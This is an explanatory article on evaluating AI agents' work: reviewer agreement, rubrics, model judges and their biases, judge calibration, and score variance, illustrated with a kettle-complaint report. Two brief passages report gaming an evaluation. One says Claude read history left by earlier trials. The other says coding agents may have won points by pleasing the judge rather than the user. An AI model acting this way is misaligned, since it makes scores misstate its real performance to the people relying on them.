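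Fleiss' kappa is a common measure of agreement among more than two reviewers. *ReportLogic* (2026) uses it together with the average agreement between pairs of reviewers. Lv and colleagues had at least three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and found raw agreement of 71.4% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is 50% when reviewers choose between two reports and preferences are about even, so (71.4 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.428.

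GDPval's experts agreed at a similar rate, 71%. Each grader's verdict is scored as 1 if the model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would average 50% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa and argue that the usual statistics are less suitable for ordered scores like these. But weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered scores, and either would have made the 71% easier to interpret.

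Agreement can be much higher on narrow questions. It reached a kappa of 0.841 over 3,695 judgements on the coverage criteria in DRBench Pro. Agreement also depends on how close the choices are in quality. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept the two best reports for each question, which makes disagreement more likely, and GDPval's experts agreed most about the weakest models.

### Mistakes, unclear criteria and taste

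A and B disagree about 25 reports, and the numbers don't show why. For each of those reports, the shop has to ask both reviewers for the reason for their judgment and the passage that prompted it.

Sometimes A and B disagree because one of them made a mistake. If B accepted a report that wrongly says 7 tickets mention the lid, B will probably change the verdict after seeing the tickets. In other cases, both read carefully but understood a criterion such as "leads with the main problem" differently, and the shop has to rewrite the criterion rather than correct a reviewer. Sometimes A prefers a terse list, B prefers a short narrative, and neither changes their mind after hearing the other. Training is unlikely to remove this difference in taste.

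When two reviewers disagree, it helps to give them some of the same reports again a few weeks later without saying they are repeats. A reviewer who reverses many of their own verdicts is inconsistent. If both keep the same verdicts and reasons, a stable difference in standards or taste is more likely.

Lv and colleagues found higher agreement on legal topics (a kappa of 0.503) than on the arts (0.348). The arts may leave more room for taste, but harder or vaguer questions could also explain the lower figure.

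The shop should handle a split vote according to why the reviewers disagree. If two of three reviewers accept a report with the wrong number of lids, the majority is wrong. But when they disagree about tone, the shop should record the split instead of only the majority's verdict, because the dissenting vote helps predict how some readers will react.

### A rubric for the kettle report

"Is the report insightful?" is a poor criterion because reviewers can answer it only by saying how they feel about the report. The shop can replace it with questions about what an insightful report on 12 tickets would contain. The last three questions below do this, and the others cover facts, support and coverage:

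| | Question | Part of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the report say that 5 of the 12 tickets mention a leaking lid? | Facts |
| 2 | Does every other statement about customers have a ticket behind it? | Support |
| 3 | Does the report mention the scald? | Coverage |
| 4 | Does it name a further pattern across the tickets and list the tickets that show it? | Insight |
| 5 | Does it say that 12 complaints can't show what share of all kettles leak? | Insight |
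| 6 | Does the first paragraph recommend a next step and give a reason for it? | Insight and fitness for the reader |

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and a reviewer can point to the sentence that settles it. The shop might require every document to pass the first two, since false information could lead a manager to a bad decision however good the rest of the document is. A language model could also apply the rubric, once somebody has measured how often it answers wrongly.

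The rubric can give the same score to findings that aren't equally useful, though. One report might show that all five leaking kettles came from the same delivery, which could help the shop identify exactly which ones to recall. Another might show that most of the complaints arrived on a Monday. Both get a yes on question 4. The rubric also gives no credit for enjoyable prose or for a discovery its writer didn't anticipate. A developer who tunes the agent to these six questions may end up with reports that answer them and do little else. It's worth adding an open question, such as "Would you send this to the manager as it stands, and why?", and reading the answers without scoring them.

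Taking questions from experts' own reports doesn't fully solve this. *RubricAtlas* turns the analysis in such reports into questions that can apply to other reports. Its first author checked 297 links between a question and the material it came from, and rated 77.8% faithful, 15.2% partly faithful and 7.1% not faithful.

### Criteria that change during the reading

A reviewer using question 6 might accept ten reports that recommend a next step, then read one that recommends recalling every kettle the shop has ever sold. The reviewer now realises that the step should be in proportion to the evidence, but several of the ten reports already accepted may have the same fault.

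People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which nine practitioners used a tool for building graders. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

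Later work tries to make rubric changes early. In *CompareDR*, three reviewers mark each proposed rubric item to keep, revise or remove, and the rubric is final before any report is evaluated. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the rubric by having an agent attempt the task. For every item that doesn't get full marks, a model decides whether the agent, the task or the rubric is at fault. The system then repairs faults in the task and the rubric and tries again, and it discards the task if the same item is still defective after three rounds. Models do all of this in *WorkGenesis*, but human reviewers could diagnose each item that loses marks in the same way.

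A sensible procedure for the shop is to read perhaps 15 varied reports, rewrite the rubric, freeze it, and then grade all the reports with it, including those 15. If a later report exposes another gap, the shop can revise the rubric, but it has to regrade the old reports before comparing scores. Otherwise it may think the agent has got worse when the reviewers have only become stricter. Shankar and colleagues' findings suggest that no version will be final, because a new agent can produce new kinds of reports.

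### Creative work

Reviewers can check many things about creative work done for a client. The Remote Labor Index, one of the benchmarks that Brand and Burnham review, uses 240 real freelance projects, such as animating a pair of earbuds or arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments. Three experts decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. They are told to judge as a reasonable client would, which gives them a common point of view even if their tastes differ. An arrangement with the wrong instruments fails even if it sounds good. In February 2026, the best model matched the freelancer on only 4% of the projects, while the best score on GDPval was 74%. The two benchmarks use similar judging methods, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in the tasks.

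Fiction isn't written for a client, and different groups of readers can want different things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon studied this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Three AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

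When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. Ordinary readers had no such clear preference. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Ordinary readers' preferences also shifted towards the AI writing. The passages were short imitations, so the study can't show whether readers would prefer a whole AI-written novel.

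In the first part of that experiment, averaging all the readers' votes would have hidden the difference between the two groups. A publisher of literary fiction might care more about the experts, while a company that sells bedtime stories should probably ask parents and children. Evaluators have to choose the readers before collecting votes, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick the group that liked the result.

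## Using a language model as the judge and measuring its errors

The shop can ask people to read 15 kettle reports, but probably not 500 every time it changes the agent's instructions. A model judge can do much of that reading. Its prompt contains the original request, the agent's output, a criterion and any material it needs, such as the 12 tickets. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format, usually with a short reason, so that code can collect the results.

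The judge's prompt has to include whatever the verdict depends on. If a model must decide whether a refund followed the shop's policy, but the prompt leaves out the policy, it can only guess from what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal point out that the usual name for this method, "LLM-as-a-judge", describes how a verdict is produced, not why anyone should trust it. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct) had no specification to work from.

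### Forms of model judge

| Form | The judge receives | It returns |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | One report and a scale | 7 out of 10 |
| Comparison | Two reports | A, B or tie |
| Reference check | One report and a known good one | Whether they agree on the facts |
| Narrow question | One report and one criterion | Yes, no or unknown |

Single scores and comparisons have the same strengths and weaknesses whether a model or a person makes them. A reference check by a model overcomes the main fault of BLEU, since the model can detect that "The lid leaks, according to 5 of 12 tickets" means the same as the expert's sentence. When the judge is given narrow questions, the model answers each one and ordinary code adds up the points.

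Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality. It also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, because otherwise it may invent a reason for a verdict. A prompt for question 4 of the kettle rubric might be:

```
Question: Apart from the leaking lid, does the report name
a pattern across the tickets and list the tickets that show it?

"yes":     it does, and every listed ticket shows the pattern
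"no":      it names no such pattern, lists no tickets,
           or lists a ticket that doesn't show the pattern
"unknown": the report or a listed ticket is missing or unreadable

Ignore the report's length, layout and tone.

Return JSON with three fields:
  quote     the sentence in the report that names the pattern
  tickets   the ticket numbers you checked
  answer    "yes", "no" or "unknown"

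REPORT: (text)
TICKETS: (text)
```

Code can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the report. It should send "unknown" answers to a person, because if it counted them as "no", the agent would lose points whenever the evaluation harness failed to load a ticket.

### Checking claims against sources

A research report may contain a hundred claims with links to web pages, and a judge that reads only the report can't tell whether the pages support them. The usual solution is to check each claim separately.

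The checker starts by extracting the claims and the source cited for each. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use a parser, which is ordinary code, to find the citations in a report. The checker then fetches each source. Code can do this too, since a working link returns the status code 200. Next, the judge compares the claim with the passage. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) separates two questions, whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Its example is a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it doesn't support the claim.

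The last step is counting. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. It then reports the average and the share of pairs with full support. For four claims in a kettle report, this might look as follows:

| Claim | What the cited ticket says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A customer was scalded | "Boiling water ran over my hand, and I have a burn" | 1 |
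| The lid leaked and ruined a worktop | The lid leaked | 0 |
| The shop ignored an email | The shop replied after three days | −1 |
| A customer wants a replacement | "Please send me a new one" | 1 |

The average is 0.25, and half of the pairs have full support. This scale can't show whether an unsupported claim is false, because a ticket that contradicts the claim and one that never mentions it both get −1. *CompareDR* instructs its judge to distinguish "contradicted" from "insufficient material", and not to treat a failure to fetch a source as a contradiction. The judge also checks separately whether the citation supports the claim and whether all the evidence together does. If the report cites ticket 6 for a leak that only ticket 7 describes, the claim is true but the citation is wrong.

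Checks like these find faults that a reader would easily miss. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models. Even for the strongest, the cited sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, although more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the sources were relevant. When two of the leading models made 150 tool calls instead of 2, their reports had more sources, but the share of claims those sources supported fell by about 42% on average.

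The judge also makes mistakes. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers and a judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher didn't. One system wrote most of the claims that were hard to interpret, and excluding that system's claims raised agreement to 75%.

If a judge's errors go in both directions, they can partly cancel out in the total. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports a check of 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 each of supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. Human experts who saw the same evidence rated 37 claims as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as having insufficient evidence. "Refuted" was the least reliable verdict, because the experts and the judge often disagreed about whether a source contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. A judge like this may be good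 enough to estimate how many claims have support, but not to decide which sentences to delete. The lenient judge in the other study would get the total wrong too.

### Cost, speed and agreement with people

Price is the strongest practical argument for model judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that a verdict, which took two calls to the model, cost about 0.1 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. At the lower price, the shop could ask all six rubric questions about 500 reports for about 3 dollars. A single expert review in GDPval cost about 86 dollars and took 109 minutes. GDPval's experts reviewed much longer work than the chat answers in Soumik's tests, so the cost ratio for comparable work would be smaller, but still very large. A shop that can afford to grade every version of its agent will notice declines that it would miss with one human review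 a year.

On some tasks, judges also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and popularised the use of models as judges. Soumik reports that they found GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Some of the best results since then have come from checking citations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with the majority verdict of three people on five kinds of label, and found kappas between 0.79 and 0.88. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which tests written surveys of research, a judge decided which facts were important enough to include. Compared with the majority of the human annotators, its rates of false passes and false fails were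 both under 10%.

A judge's criticism can also help an agent improve its work. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents revise their programs using feedback from a judge. Scores rose by an average of 10 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working in Claude Code, rose from 77 to 96 out of 100 with the feedback, but only to 83 when given a second attempt without feedback. The same judge scored the revisions, so agents may have gained some points by satisfying the judge rather than the user. But some revisions clearly fixed the program. One login service that had failed to compile ran after the revision and returned the response the user had asked for.

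### Order, length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges favoured answers because of their position, their length or the model that wrote them. Soumik tested for such biases in five models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers with equivalent content, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time, picks the shorter one 20% and otherwise declares a tie scores +0.40.

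| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers | Agreement with people, simple prompt | Agreement with people, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

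The last two columns come from 400 MT-Bench comparisons. In the combined method, the judge reasons step by step, scores five criteria and repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. The improvements for Gemini Flash and Claude are too large to be explained by chance, but Gemini Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear improvement. These agreement rates look low compared with the 80% from 2023, but the figures may not be comparable because Soumik counts a missed tie as an error.

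The order of presentation hardly mattered in this test, with a bias of at most 0.04 for any judge, but the test showed the judge the same answer twice, which is easy to call a tie. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used answers that differed and found that swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random variation alone can't explain that figure, because if a judge chooses one answer with probability p each time, regardless of position, two verdicts will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The judges were older open models, and the worst of them, Gemma 2, changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs. Newer judges may well do better, but the shop should test its own.

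To correct for the effect of order, the shop can ask the judge twice, swapping the reports the second time. On MT-Bench, this alone raised Gemini Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 73.4% to 62.3%, because conflicting verdicts counted as ties and a tie was always wrong. The shop could send those pairs to a person instead of counting them as ties.

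Length bias is harder to correct, and Soumik found no method that reduced it for every judge. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut off at 40% of its length, so the bias isn't simply an inability to tell padding from substance. The one-page limit on the kettle report helps because it leaves little room for padding.

The strongest bias was towards text with headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose with the same content. On 30 pairs of such texts, two people preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them. This should remove most of the remaining bias, though the study didn't test it. If layout matters to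 the manager, a separate judge can assess it in the original file.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge that often votes for its own model family may be biased, or the family may just write better answers. Awuni and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing different judges' support for the same family. Answers from Yi, the weakest of four families, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and for the others, would have shown almost no bias in Yi and a very large bias in Qwen, the strongest family. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because the judges tended to favour text they could predict easily.

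Asking narrow questions reduces a judge's bias towards its own outputs but doesn't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the predictions with the real results. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass for its own program as for an unrelated model's. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A plausible explanation for the bias is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program misunderstands it again when judging. When judging whether outputs followed simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

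A majority vote among judges from five families was at least as accurate on those simple instructions and less biased, though some self-preference remained. The shop can also choose a judge from a different family than its agent. If it's comparing an agent built on GPT with one built on Claude, it needs a judge from a third family.

### Wording, changing verdicts and limited expertise

A small change in the judge's prompt can change the verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same requests in different words and compared how often their verdicts changed with how often they changed when the prompt stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks, and by far the most when the judge had to choose a grade on an ordered scale, which is one more reason to prefer yes-or-no questions. Freezing the prompt prevents its wording from causing differences between two versions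 of the agent, but it doesn't show that the wording is right. To check that, the shop has to try several wordings and compare the judge's verdicts under each with human verdicts.

Judges also give different verdicts on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, the most reliable model tested, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, similar to human agreement in some studies, but with each other only 76% of the time. Even small inconsistencies matter when agents are close in quality. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, the uncertainty from repeating one judge was about as large as the usual gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

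The usual remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict, which makes the result more stable but not always more accurate. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a report and its errors are independent across runs, a majority of three is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But if the judge is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because the report is wrong but well formatted, a majority of three is right 21.6% of the time.

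A judge may also lack the knowledge to assess the work. Pombal and colleagues' judges were right about simple instructions 81% to 91% of the time, but they were right about code tests 46% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Evaluators can avoid this problem with code by running it. In other fields, they can give the judge an expert's reference answer or have an expert do the grading. Reasoning step by step may also help. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar's deceptive pairs from 74% to 87%, but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

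### Consistent and still wrong in Trace2Eval

Shi and colleagues' study shows why a judge's agreement with itself doesn't prove that its grades are right. Trace2Eval rebuilds 129 tasks from real sessions in which people used coding agents. A judge collects its own evidence and grades each finished program three times, giving it 0, 1 or 2 on 11 dimensions, such as whether it runs, how readable the code is and how well the interface works. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 average 1.67 and have a self-consistency of two thirds. Grades of 2, 2 and 2 have a self-consistency of 1, even if a person would give the program 0.

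To compare the judge with people, two software developers graded 56 programs independently. A third person read their grades and reasons, examined the programs and set the final reference grade. On whether each dimension was at least partly usable, meaning a grade above 0, the judge matched the reference 93.0% of the time and the developers 92.9%. That seems to justify replacing the developers. On the full three-level scale, after correcting for chance, the picture changes:

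| Kappa with the reference grades | Developers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.397 | 0.387 |
| Whether the code runs | 0.762 | 0.287 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.732 | 0.138 |
| Robustness | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Weighted average of all 11 | 0.542 | 0.173 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the third person had seen the developers' grades. The judge still agreed less with the two developers (weighted kappa of 0.144) than they agreed with each other (0.341), though this gap is smaller.

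A judge that gave every program the same grade would also get a zero for robustness. It would be perfectly consistent, and if it always chose the middle grade, it would never be more than one point from the reference, but it couldn't tell a robust program from a fragile one. Shi and colleagues had also rewritten the judge's instructions over several rounds to bring its grades closer to the human ones. They don't describe a separate set of programs for the final comparison, so agreement on new work could be even lower.

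They conclude that the judge can partly replace human graders, but people should still assess the finer points of quality. That seems reasonable for this judge. It could filter out unusable programs, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to choose between two good ones.

### Calibrating the judge and correcting its score

Calibration means measuring how often the judge is wrong, so that the shop can allow for its errors. Experts label a sample of reports as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts. The shop can use some of these reports to write the judge's prompt, but it has to set the rest aside until the prompt is final. Otherwise the prompt may be tailored to the reports used to test it, making the judge look more accurate than it is.

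Suppose the unused part contains 100 good reports and 100 bad ones. The judge accepts 95 of the good reports, so its *sensitivity* is 95%. It rejects 70 of the bad ones, so its *specificity* is 70%. The other 30 bad reports are false passes. The shop then runs the judge on 1,000 new reports, and the judge passes 70% of them.

If θ is the true share of good reports, the judge passes 95% of that share and 30% of the remainder:

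0.70 = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ) = 0.30 + 0.65θ

θ = (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

So about 62% of the reports are good, not 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests. With p for the share that the judge passes, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the general formula is

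θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This judge's raw score is too high when fewer than 86% of the reports are good. When more than 86% are good, the score is too low, because the judge wrongly rejects more reports than it wrongly passes. If an agent's share of good reports rose from 60% to 90%, its raw score would rise only from 69% to 88.5%.

The corrected figure is uncertain because both samples are limited. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 70%. Most of that width comes from the 200 labelled reports. Having the judge grade a million more reports would narrow the interval only from about 8 points either side to about 7, so the shop would do better to label more reports.

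The correction also applies only to the total. About one in six of the reports this judge passes is bad, and the formula can't show which ones.

### When the correction fails

The formula keeps working if the share of good reports changes. If only 40% are good next month, the judge will pass 56%, and the correction turns that back into 40%. Some other methods, such as prediction-powered inference, can give narrower intervals but become biased when the share of good reports differs between the new reports and the labelled sample.

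The correction works only if the judge's error rates on good reports and on bad ones stay the same. A new version of the agent can easily change them. Suppose the new version makes just as many mistakes but presents them in neater reports, and the judge now rejects only half of the bad ones. If 62% of the reports are still good, the judge passes about 78% of all reports. The old correction turns this into 73%, so the shop wrongly concludes that the share of good reports has risen by 11 points.

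The same can happen when the shop asks for a different kind of document, rewords the judge's prompt or switches to another judge. After any such change, the shop should label a fresh sample and measure both rates again. It should also do this from time to time even if it has changed nothing, because customers may start complaining about something new. If the shop adds deliberately poor reports to the labelled sample, they may be easier to reject than the agent's real mistakes, which would make the judge's specificity look too good.

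The formula can't reliably correct for a weak judge either. If the judge accepts 60% of good reports and 55% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes 20 points in the result. The method also treats the experts' labels as correct, although experts disagree about reports too.

Since people have to label a sample anyway, the shop could skip the judge and use the share of good reports in a random sample. Lee and colleagues calculate when adding a judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time to do this, even with unlimited outputs to grade. At 90% accuracy, it helps when the true share of good outputs is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots'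 answers, met the condition for improving precision, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1 mini met it.

The kettle judge narrowly fails the same test. Without any judge, the shop could use a random sample of 200 labelled reports to estimate the true share to within about 7 percentage points, which is at least as precise as the corrected score at its best. The judge becomes useful with the next version of the agent, when the shop can reuse the old labels instead of asking experts for 200 more, as long as the new version's mistakes are about as easy to spot as the old version's.

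## Repeating trials and deciding whether the agent got better or worse

Suppose the shop rewrites its agent's instructions and runs the old and new versions once each on the same 40 refund tasks. The old version passes 34 (85%) and the new version passes 36 (90%), but the old version might also pass 36 if the shop ran it again. To tell whether the new instructions helped, the shop first has to know how much the score varies between runs of the same version.

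### Why the same task gives different results

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is sampling, in which a language model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and should produce the same output each time.

A tiny difference early in a run can change everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier words before choosing the next one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place.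 The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. One of the models in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the result then describes a different system. The shop should test its agent at the temperature it will use with customers.

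### Server load

Runs can differ even when the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that it is mostly wrong to attribute this, as is common, to the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor finishes calculations it runs at the same time. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row on such a processor.

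Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities the model calculates. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher. The shop's agent may therefore write something different depending on how many requests other companies' customers are sending at that moment.

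Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. The texts then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with "Queens, New York" in 992 and "New York City" in 8. The researchers replaced the relevant parts of the code with *batch-invariant* versions, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. When they ran the prompt another 1,000 times, all the texts were identical.

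This change makes replies slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Much of the slowdown came from code that nobody had yet optimised heavily, so the difference may have shrunk since. The larger obstacle for the shop is that only the server's operator can make the change.

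Repeatable answers are useful for debugging, but they aren't necessarily correct. If the model had given a false birthplace, batch-invariant code would have repeated it 1,000 times. A deterministic refund agent that passes once will pass again on the same input, but it may fail when a customer writes "kettel" instead of "kettle". The shop would still need many trials with varied messages.

### Tools, websites and computing resources

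An agent also reacts to what its tools return, and if it searches the live web, the pages may have changed since the last trial. According to *WebForge* (2026), one project found that 12% of the web tasks it sampled from a benchmark expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that sites may block automated visitors with puzzles, and that a change in the underlying data can make the reference answer wrong. A practice copy of the shop's systems avoids most of these problems, provided every trial starts from the same clean state. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history left by earlier trials.

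An agent's score can also depend on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running the same Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench tasks with six different limits on computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Strict limits killed some trials when memory use briefly peaked. Generous limits also let the agent use otherwise impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. Pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day too, though Anthropic hasn't measured this formally. Running trials at several times and on several days helps average out such effects.

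### Simulated customers

A shop can't hire hundreds of people to ask for refunds each time it changes a prompt, so a second language model usually plays the customer. This adds randomness and makes the score depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the simulated customer on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If the shop upgraded both the agent and the simulated customer, it could easily credit the agent with an improvement that came from the customer.

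Simulated customers tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. A simulated customer tends to give its name, email address and order number at once, while a person may just ask for help with a return. People were also ruder, and 29.0% of their messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

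The gap between simulated and real results depends on who the real customers are. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. They also report that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks, because it succeeded with American participants in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had failed in all five simulated trials. Some of that difference is probably chance. If testers pick tasks because the agent failed all five trials, it will usually do a little better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer.

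The shop can still use a simulated customer to compare two versions of its agent, as long as it keeps the simulated customer's model and instructions fixed. The shop needs some trials with people to estimate how the agent will do with real customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the agents still rank in the same order.

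### Silent model updates

The model itself may change without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term *silent update* for an undisclosed change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves. The change may be new model weights, or only a different safety filter or a new rule for routing requests.

Developers often request a model by a general name, which the provider can point at a newer version. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. The shop should request a dated version where it can. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one in its published evaluations.

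It's easy to mistake random variation in a model's output for an unannounced model update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and one written the next day failed a test. The provider may have changed something, as the paper suggests, but sampling alone would also produce an occasional failure.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as refunding or refusing. As with the paired runs in a metamorphic test, some of the disagreements will be due to chance, so the shop needs to know how often the old version disagrees with itself before it interprets the new version's figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check by comparing two samples from the same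 model.

For the same reason, the shop should run both versions today, in alternating order, rather than compare the new version's score with last month's score for the old one. A busy server or an unannounced update will then affect both.

### How much scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the full set ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Scores still varied at temperature zero. A developer who ran each version of an agent once could therefore see a gain of two or three points when nothing had improved.

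These were open models from 2025 and earlier, but newer agents' scores also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, ran eight agents three times each. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. Results on single tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

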